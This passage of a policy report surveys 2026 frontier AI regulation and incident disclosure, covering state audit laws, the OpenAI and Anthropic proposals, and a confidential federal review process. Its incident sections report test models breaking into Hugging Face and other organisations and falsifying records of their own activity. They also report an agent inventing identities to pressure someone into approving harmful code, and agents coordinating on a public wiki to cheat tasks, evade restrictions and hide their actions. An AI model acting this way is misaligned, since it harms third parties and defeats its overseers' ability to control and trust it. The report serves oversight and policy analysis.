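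Illinois restored the audits with SB 315, which passed on May 29, four days before OpenAI published its proposal, according to BillTrack50. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first of the state laws to make developers hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

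DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar apart from the audits. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a large developer would find it hard to avoid all three.

An audit could help in a case like the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders could not establish how OpenAI had interpreted its policy before the release, but an auditor with access to the company's records might have. The auditor would still have had to decide what an ambiguous sentence in the policy meant.

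### What OpenAI would require

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, OpenAI proposes "reverse federalism", in which states work out a common set of rules and Congress adopts it nationwide. Developers would publish safety policies and transparency reports, protect unreleased weights, and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year. This was a considerable change from August 2025, when OpenAI asked California to accept a signed safety agreement as compliance.

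OpenAI's list of risks is longer than Anthropic's and includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its rule on incidents is looser. The blueprint refers to incidents "involving deployed models", so a failure during internal testing might not count, and it gives no deadline for reporting incidents.

The main federal addition is a required evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that already tests some models by agreement with developers, would run these evaluations once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain what it had done about them. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

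OpenAI's most urgent concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Under its proposal, developers would give CAISI measurements of their progress towards it, and certified outside assessors would check these periodically. OpenAI argues that competitive pressure could intensify without shared measurements. The race models described earlier suggest this is true only in some cases, because developers who learn they are level with their rivals may hurry more. Sending the figures to CAISI without publishing them all would avoid part of that problem.

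The companies also disagree about when federal law should override state law. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same frontier safety risks once a comprehensive federal law is in place. Anthropic would accept an override only for specific functions, and only if the federal law at least matched the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Even this narrower override could weaken a state rule, because Anthropic's proposed deadline for incident reports is five times as long as New York's, and incident reporting could be among the functions the override covered.

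### Who would be told what

| Recipient | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Safety policy, risk reports, some system cards, a general description of security, the evaluator's review | Safety policy, transparency reports, CAISI's findings and the developer's response |
| Government | Annual certificate, incident reports, security details on request, categories of weakness found in security tests and progress on repairs, distillation attacks | Models for evaluation, measurements of self-improvement, outside assessors' findings; probably incident reports, though no recipient is named |
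| Evaluator or auditor | Unredacted risk report and system cards, the most capable models, answers to reasonable questions | Evidence of compliance for the auditor and measurements of self-improvement for assessors, with no detailed rules on access |
| Other developers | A channel for reporting distillation attacks and defences; voluntary sharing under a safe harbor | Voluntary sharing with "legal certainty" |

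Developers could read whatever their rivals made public, but they would have to share almost nothing with each other directly. Anthropic comes closest to proposing an exception. It asks governments to create a channel for sharing information about distillation attacks, but its proposal would not clearly require developers to use the channel to warn one another. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already exchange this information through the Frontier Model Forum, so the channel would mainly help by including covered developers that are not members.

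If thieves stole one developer's weights through a flaw in software that its rivals also used, Anthropic's framework would give the developer 15 days to tell the agency, which would then inform other parts of the government. Nobody would have to warn the rivals. CERT/CC, which coordinates software disclosures, would ask at once who else needed to know. A federal agency could do the same by sending other developers a warning that did not name the victim. This would take little effort, and including it would improve both proposals.

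Anthropic and OpenAI both want to make voluntary information sharing legally safer. Anthropic wants a safe harbor for sharing jailbreak data, threat intelligence, defensive research, distillation defences and methods of vetting users. It also wants antitrust exemptions for sharing intelligence about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI wants legal certainty for sharing threat intelligence, evaluation methods, lessons from incidents and best practices.

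Such protection would be useful, since lawyers for the Forum's members spent about a year on their sharing agreement. But it would not give a developer a reason to warn a rival about a new capability if the developer might lose its lead by doing so.

On June 18, the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy think tank, published Fatima Faisal Khan's detailed commentary on OpenAI's blueprint. Khan describes the sharing clause as a request for an antitrust safe harbor and thinks it is too broad. Existing protections for companies that share cyber threats typically cover narrow facts, such as the technical traces of an attack. Evaluation methods and best practices are more commercially sensitive, and companies could use the same channel to agree on capability thresholds or norms for releasing models. Such agreements might reduce competition and keep new companies out.

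Khan proposes defining the permitted subjects narrowly. That would protect customers, but rivals who wanted to slow down together would also need to agree on thresholds and releases. A narrow safe harbor could protect a warning about a jailbreak while leaving an agreement to hold back dangerous models open to an antitrust challenge. Such an agreement probably needs its own legal basis, with public terms and government supervision.

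Neither company proposes a safe harbor for outside researchers who look for model flaws in good faith, which Longpre and colleagues called for in 2025. A company that received a jailbreak report would gain legal protection for passing it to a competitor, but the person who found the jailbreak could still be sued for breaking the company's terms of service.

### Undefined terms and the evaluation deadline

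Khan's broader criticism is that OpenAI's blueprint depends on definitions, measurements and institutions that do not yet exist. Khan points out that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although the term affects what developers must test, what whistleblowers can safely report and when a company is liable. The blueprint does not define a critical safety incident either. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, and four years later the government still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

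OpenAI could fairly reply that a nine-page policy paper is not a bill, and that the state laws the paper cites do contain definitions. Khan accepts part of this, and considers the duty to publish the easiest part to enact because Congress could borrow from SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Borrowing will not help with loss of control or recursive self-improvement, because there is no agreed way to measure either. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods with developers and others, but Khan warns that companies could then shape the tests used to judge them.

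Since publishing the blueprint, OpenAI has helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can apply, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. The foundation may supply some of the missing standards, but it does not remove the worry about developers' influence, since a developer is again helping to set the criteria.

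The deadline for CAISI's evaluation is a more serious weakness. If CAISI could evaluate two models at a time and five developers submitted models in the same month, three might reach the public untested. A developer could even submit in a busy month on purpose. Khan notes that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. Khan also estimates that a draft House bill would give CAISI only about $100 million a year, and suggests matching its funding to the number of evaluations or replacing automatic release at the deadline with an extension of limited length.

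There is also a good argument for OpenAI's position. Without a deadline, officials could hold a model back indefinitely by never finishing the evaluation. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, is highly critical of secret government reviews, but also wants models to be free for release when time runs out. She would let the government continue a restriction if it invoked a defined legal power and gave its reasons. OpenAI's blueprint contains no such power. Her version seems better than either an unlimited delay or an unconditional release, and it would fit well with Anthropic's option of having the agency go to court.

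Khan also doubts that the published reports would be complete. The developer would write the report and choose the redactions, and the annual audit would check only whether the developer had complied with its own policy. Khan recommends that developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator and that someone have the authority to settle disputes over redactions. Anthropic's evaluator would do some of this by reviewing the redactions, but it could only criticise them.

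OpenAI says that CAISI should take on new duties gradually, and that federal law should override state laws once the federal framework is in place. But a law can be in place years before an agency can carry it out, and during those years developers might face neither the state rules nor a working federal evaluation. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying the override until CAISI had shown that it could carry out its new duties.

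Khan questions the need for private assessors as well. There are only about five frontier developers, so the government could examine them itself, perhaps sooner than it could help build a new industry of certified firms. Government examination would also avoid the awkwardness of auditors being chosen and paid by the developers they audit.

### Should a published policy have to meet a standard?

Even with better definitions and more staff, a law could let each developer decide how much safety is enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that had predicted weak enforcement of SB 53, made this objection to the state laws in August. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* distinguishes compliance (following the published policy) from adequacy (having a policy that is good enough). The audits in Illinois's law and OpenAI's blueprint mainly check compliance,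 so a company that had promised only "appropriate" safeguards could pass every year.

ARI wants a federal regulator to set minimum standards for published policies. A developer would have to explain why its tests were sufficient, define its thresholds by a model's behaviour or test results, and state the conditions for stopping development or release. Government examiners would test models and inspect each company's work, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Private firms might eventually help check compliance, but only the government would judge adequacy.

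Anthropic had argued in 2025 that fixed standards would soon be out of date. ARI would address this by having the regulator revise the standards regularly, without ever reducing the margin of safety, and by allowing emergency orders when a danger appears too quickly for a regular revision. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

A harder problem is that a regulator cannot set a sensible limit for something it does not know how to measure. But it could at least insist that developers make specific promises. For instance, it could have rejected Google DeepMind's reference to "historical rates" of progress as too vague, even if it did not know where the threshold should be.

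Anthropic's framework instead addresses adequacy by having the evaluator judge how much risk remains. The evaluator could then catch a dangerous model even if its developer had an excellent policy. Under ARI's approach, competitors would know more about what each of them had to do, which matters if they are to rely on one another. With strong enforcement, a minimum standard could give the developers it covered the confidence they lacked in the game of careful and fast companies. It probably would not cover most Chinese developers.

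ARI would also let the regulator raise the standard for everyone once one developer had shown that a stronger safeguard was feasible. Anthropic's promise to try to match competitors' better safeguards does not bind anyone else. A binding rule could make companies wary of demonstrating an expensive safeguard that they might later want to drop, but a company that had already paid for one would want its rivals to pay too.

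ARI treats information about automated AI research differently from safety policies. Developers would file confidential reports every quarter, and within four business days of a material change. The reports would include the share of computing power used for autonomous research and the share of the AI's work that humans had checked. Only the part about safety, evaluation and oversight would have a public summary. This division is sensible because competitors would learn something about a developer's safety work but little about how close it was to automating research. ARI would also protect companies from being penalised merely for reporting truthfully, which should make it easier for them to be candid.

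### The confidential process under Executive Order 14409

While companies and advocates debated what developers should publish, the federal government was setting up a process that involved almost no publication. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, the day OpenAI released its blueprint. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop a classified method for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that its section on this process does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models.

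Officials completed the detailed framework by early August, but the White House did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). People briefed on the text told Axios that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and that it does not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). In September, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the White House had shown companies the final version without letting them scan or photograph it, so participants were relying largely on memory.

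That month, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose to say that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model.

Some secrecy is justified because, as Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But the executive order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. De Mooy points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with classified methods of assessment. The government could likewise publish which capabilities trigger a review and keep the tests secret.

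The process may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. De Mooy reports that the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days over the summer, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a two-week restricted release. About 100 organisations had approved access to advanced models, but the government had not published its criteria for choosing them. The government could therefore already hold back developers' models without the published grounds and court review that Anthropic proposed for such a power. This may be one reason large companies had come to prefer a law.

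A competitor learns even less from a confidential review than from an unaudited safety policy, because it cannot see the standard, whether a rival submitted its model, or what the government found. De Mooy recommends annual figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews, and prompt public notice of any restriction. Those figures would help Congress judge the process, but a developer deciding whether to hold back its own model would need to know how each rival's model did in review. OpenAI's blueprint would provide some of that information by requiring developers to publish CAISI's findings.

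## July to September 2026: models break into outside systems, and who was told

About a month after Anthropic and OpenAI published their June proposals, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government disclosed incidents in their own testing, and outsiders found others that OpenAI had not announced. Existing AI laws required very little of this disclosure. Most of the information came from companies that chose to disclose it or from people who found the evidence themselves.

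### Who knew, and when

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Models in training reach the internet, and a team inside OpenAI notices |
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI staff to a cybersecurity test, which they decide not to stop |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |
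| July 16 | Hugging Face, which has detected and stopped the intrusion, announces an attack by an unidentified AI system |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate its own models |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
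| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

OpenAI told the victim on the same day it learned that its models were responsible, and it told the public the next day. It was much slower to recognise the earlier warnings, which Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, trace back to late May, eight weeks before the announcement. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not realise the significance of what the team had noticed in May.

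Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* adds that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI alerted it, and that the companies first discussed the attack around July 20. This fits OpenAI's dates if the July 17 contact was only a customer's enquiry. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

Investigating alone, Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights. It found the name of an OpenAI server, but the companies confirmed the connection only when they compared their findings on July 20.

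*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that OpenAI also told the European Union's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models. The analysis gives no date, so it is unclear whether European regulators heard before the public did.

### Which disclosures the law required

| Disclosure | Date | Did AI law require it? |
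|---|---|---|
| Software flaws, to the software's maker | From July 6 | No |
| OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face | July 20 | No |
| OpenAI's report to the EU AI Office | No date given | Arguably |
| Hugging Face's report to law enforcement | By July 16 | No |
| OpenAI's public announcement and technical report | July 21 and August 26 | No |

"AI law" here means California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. Other laws may have applied, particularly to Hugging Face, the victim. It said it would contact affected customers and partners "as required", so it may have had clearer duties to notify people than the company whose models attacked it.

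The software flaws were the easiest part to disclose. The models had found previously unknown flaws in a JFrog program that OpenAI used in its test environment. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5 and reported one flaw to JFrog the next day, before the attack on Hugging Face began. It later reported others and helped JFrog check the patches. This was ordinary coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which OpenAI had promised in its 2025 policy and which protects everyone who uses the program.

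Other AI developers had more reason to care that models under test had found and used those flaws. Vulnerability disclosure has no obvious recipient for that news, because JFrog could fix its program but not OpenAI's models. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incident. It is writing a procedure that will define which behaviour staff must escalate and who coordinates notices to affected parties.

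OpenAI (2026) reported on July 28 that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It said it would continue to notify the services' owners directly.

The public accounts were detailed. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face published a 23-page technical report in late July, with contributions from OpenAI. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that METR had only partial access to company data, but the investigation still found that about 700 AI agents had acted together and had often tried to hide what they had done. The investigation was a stronger check than most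 developers promise in their safety policies, but OpenAI decided whether to allow it and how much to show.

### Why California's law probably did not apply

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but most of the law's categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage. Those categories do not appear to cover the attack on Hugging Face, in which an AI model broke out of a test and the company lost credentials, private code and a limited amount of internal data.

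The best argument for a duty to report relies on the law's category for deception that materially raises catastrophic risk, because that category does not require anyone to be hurt. LawAI notes that some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own activity. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but it probably does not apply here because the test was meant to measure hacking ability.

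OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the deception showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, and LawAI doubts that any developer could judge this confidently. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, which would make it awkward to argue that the increase was immaterial. But a company that wanted to avoid reporting could have made a defensible argument that it didn't have to report.

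OpenAI might also have been exempt from reporting because SB 53 covers only incidents involving models above its computing threshold. Public information does not show whether the internal research model that led the attack was that large. If OpenAI did file a report in California, outsiders might never know, because these reports are confidential.

Large developers send California confidential summaries of internal risk. These could have covered the danger, but only if OpenAI had assessed it. LawAI points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly.

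### Why the EU's law may have done better

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The definition is a poor fit, because legislators wrote it for finished AI systems before they added rules for the underlying models. It covers:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
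- violations of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Harm to property is the only kind of harm that could plausibly describe what happened to Hugging Face, and LawAI thinks "property" probably means physical property. On a literal reading, OpenAI therefore did not have to report the incident.

The European Commission, which enforces these rules, reads them more broadly. Its guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, and the Code of Practice that OpenAI signed has similar wording. One of the Commission's examples is "self-exfiltration", where a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. This reading suits the purpose of the rules, since a regulator wants to know about dangerous models whether or not they cause physical damage. But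 the guidelines and the Code do not bind the courts.

The Act also mainly covers models on the EU market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack, so the model alone could not have created a duty to report. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, became public on July 9, two days before the intrusion began. LawAI considers Sol's involvement the more natural trigger for that duty, and argues that a report on Sol would have to include the research model.

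If OpenAI had launched Sol a month later, the case for a legal duty would have been weaker, though the danger would have been the same. Some scholars think a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, but that reading would not cover a model that stays inside the company. The EU's better result therefore depended on a broad reading of the law and perhaps on when OpenAI launched Sol.

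Two other incidents are reasons for caution. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. In June, an Australian government health portal was breached, and OpenAI has not said whether it reported it.

### Reporting incidents before anyone is hurt

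A California executive order has since told state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control of the kind seen at OpenAI. LawAI proposes to make four kinds of event reportable whether or not they cause harm:

- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or their alteration or theft
- a model getting around its developer's controls
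- a cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously
- damage to or disruption of critical infrastructure

A developer can observe these things, so it would not have to estimate catastrophic risk first. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including small or unreleased ones. Developers would also need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, because otherwise a company could avoid reporting them by not looking for them. This requirement is relevant to OpenAI's case, in which the longest delay came before the company understood what its models were doing.

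LawAI also wants developers to report near misses and anything else they consider materially important to public safety. Such a requirement is harder to enforce because a developer could decide that an embarrassing event was unimportant. It could also discourage companies from discussing near misses with each other, as the Frontier Model Forum warned. Protecting those who report would help. The EU's Code already provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and LawAI suggests considering a fuller safe harbor, like aviation's.

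The most useful proposal for coordination would let California send confidential alerts to developers exposed to the same weakness. Neither company's June proposals included this step.

### What other developers disclosed

Anthropic began checking its own tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. By July 24, it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, Claude had broken into the systems of a real organisation during an exercise that should have had no internet access. Anthropic told the victims on July 27 and the public on July 30.

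The earliest of these incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions, although in the most serious case Claude had reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Without Anthropic's voluntary search, they might never have found out.

The first search also missed a case, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for an outside review by METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic disclosed this on September 9. By then it had scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases of similar severity.

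Anthropic published its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10, after the January break-in but about six months before the company discovered it. A developer can therefore write an honest risk report that omits the most relevant fact because the developer doesn't yet know about it.

Anthropic also corrected its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' account of their beliefs.

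A competitor that read Anthropic's July account might have checked only whether its test machines could reach the internet. The September correction gave it a reason to test its models' behaviour as well. Vulnerability notices also often appear in stages, and Anthropic was right to publish quickly, but it should have been more cautious about causes in the July account.

Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reports that Meta confirmed the incident on August 5, after The Information revealed it. Meta had learned of it from Irregular, an outside company that runs cybersecurity tests. Irregular said the cause was the same fault in its test environment that had affected Anthropic. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts.

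The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed an incident of its own that week. WTOP News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during the institute's tests. In one case, an agent invented online identities to pressure someone into approving harmful code. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards. It said it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Government testing can also cause accidents, so the same reporting rules should probably apply to it.

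### The German website

OpenAI was less forthcoming about another incident. On September 4, Reuters' *Rogue OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected* reported that AI agents had turned DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, into a message board. Outside researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by agents, starting in May. The agents exchanged ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing.

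Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that legal advisers and others had resisted attempts to widen the company's investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and said the German activity would not have belonged in the report on the Hugging Face breach because the two were unrelated. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents were its own, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026).

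OpenAI's explanation is reasonable, but it does not cover why the company published nothing else about the site. The August report had already described agents leaving messages for one another on OpenAI's internal systems. A competitor would have wanted to know that the agents were also doing this on the public internet.

The German case would probably fall outside California's definition, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Whether it involved hacking is disputed. It was still important evidence about how models behave, because agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to cooperate. Rules based on the amount of damage will tend to miss cases like this, from which other developers can learn a great deal even though little harm was done.

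Another outside researcher later found that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face itself for weaknesses in May, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what the company had described publicly. There was no evidence that the probing had led to a breach at the time. Reuters also reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them.

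### Did the warnings arrive in time?

A warning from OpenAI could not have prevented Anthropic's incidents in January and April, because they happened before OpenAI had noticed anything. But a warning in late May could have started Anthropic's search eight weeks sooner. The search took two days to find three cases, so the victims of any earlier intrusions might have learned of them by early June. To give that warning, OpenAI would have had to understand what its team had seen, and it did not.

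Anthropic began its search within days of OpenAI's announcement and gave the announcement as the reason. It did not mention a private warning through the Frontier Model Forum, to which both companies belong. There may still have been one, but a public blog post evidently prompted the action that the Forum's channel was meant to make possible. Anthropic encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews, but no law required them to do so or to publish the results.

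Anthropic told Irregular about the fault on July 27, and Irregular later told Meta that one of Meta's models had been affected. Irregular's test environment was in effect a shared component, like the OpenSSL library that contained the Heartbleed bug, so one customer's discovery could protect the others. But SB 53 puts its reporting duties on AI developers and does not require a testing company to warn its other clients.

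OpenAI's announcement also carried less competitive risk than a warning about a new capability usually would, because Hugging Face had already published and was investigating, and OpenAI could expect the connection to come out. The public did not yet know about the German incident, so it is a better test of what a company will volunteer, and OpenAI did not volunteer it. The incidents also had political consequences. Dario Amodei cited the Hugging Face breach when he called for slower development in September, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Developers now have to consider that a disclosure may bring new rules as well as bad publicity.

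### What the safety policies had said about testing

Published safety policies had mostly used testing to find dangers and paid less attention to the risks of testing itself. METR's list of nine elements common to these policies includes eliciting a model's full capabilities, but not containing the model during the tests. Regulators also encourage thorough testing. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to report results for "fully elicited" models, and the AI Act requires adversarial testing.

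To measure a model's full hacking ability, OpenAI and Anthropic switched off safeguards that they use in their products. That is sensible only if the test environment is secure. Competitors could learn little about the test environment's security from the published policies, and nothing in those policies would have led Hugging Face to expect an attack from a safety test.

Under a policy based on capability thresholds, a test can be dangerous before its result triggers any protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level, but OpenAI has to test the model to find out whether it has reached that level. A developer could avoid this problem by treating an untested model as dangerous until the results show otherwise.

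SB 53 required developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use, but a company could meet this requirement with a general description, and nobody outside the company had to inspect the test environment. A more useful policy would specify who checks that the test environment is isolated, who watches the test, and who can stop it. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test could continue even though they had evidence that something was wrong.

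OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced stricter controls. OpenAI is restricting internet access and building a system that can end a test if staff do not respond to an alert. Anthropic has set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards, and has promised to regularly publish findings about its models' behaviour, under clear criteria. Irregular said it was preparing a paper on how to contain such tests, which other developers could use to avoid similar accidents.

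## September to December 2026: outside evaluators, an accord and proposed limits on pace

In September 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. In the statement *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describe the pause as a real competitive disadvantage. They complain that OpenAI increasingly has to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

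California's legislators designed SB 53 to inform the public and the state, and it does little to answer that complaint. In the autumn, the leading developers turned to forms of disclosure that might answer it. They let outside evaluators into their offices and signed an accord with the president. OpenAI and Anthropic also published training figures that developers normally keep secret.

### Amodei's plan for evaluators inside the companies

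On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together with such devotion that a more capable but equally misaligned group could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

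By "pacing" he did not mean a halt to training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
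3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called them the key to verifying any promise about pace. Rivals can learn what Anthropic intends from its safety policy, but an on-site evaluator could check whether staff had actually cut a test machine off from the internet.

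Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei urged companies to set voluntary standards together without waiting for legislation, and expected this to go better with permanent evaluators in place.

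### What the evaluators may see and publish

The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that, as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

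The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent anyone from working at both companies, and such evaluators are best placed to judge whether the two meet the same standard.

On October 15 Anthropic announced that METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face breach, had begun work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators therefore see this information in confidence and publish their evidence and conclusions. The theory of races recommends a similar arrangement, in which competitors learn how careful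 a developer is but not exactly how far ahead it is.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with a pilot involving four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Its search will include failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

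Apollo Research's task is the most relevant to a worried competitor. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will ask whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether someone reading the model's reasoning would notice it.

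| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| Publication | Findings on risks, incidents and company practices, with no veto for Anthropic | Two reports, including the questions Apollo could not assess |
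| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR can question them publicly | Confidential information, which can include the evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms of METR's access and describes three tiers of evaluator at Anthropic. Only METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

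The main difficulty at OpenAI is publishing what staff say. Apollo cannot publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. This is useful because readers will draw an inference from the refusal. But an engineer who knows that a safeguard failed may have no document to prove it. METR had asked developers in general to allow private interviews with staff.

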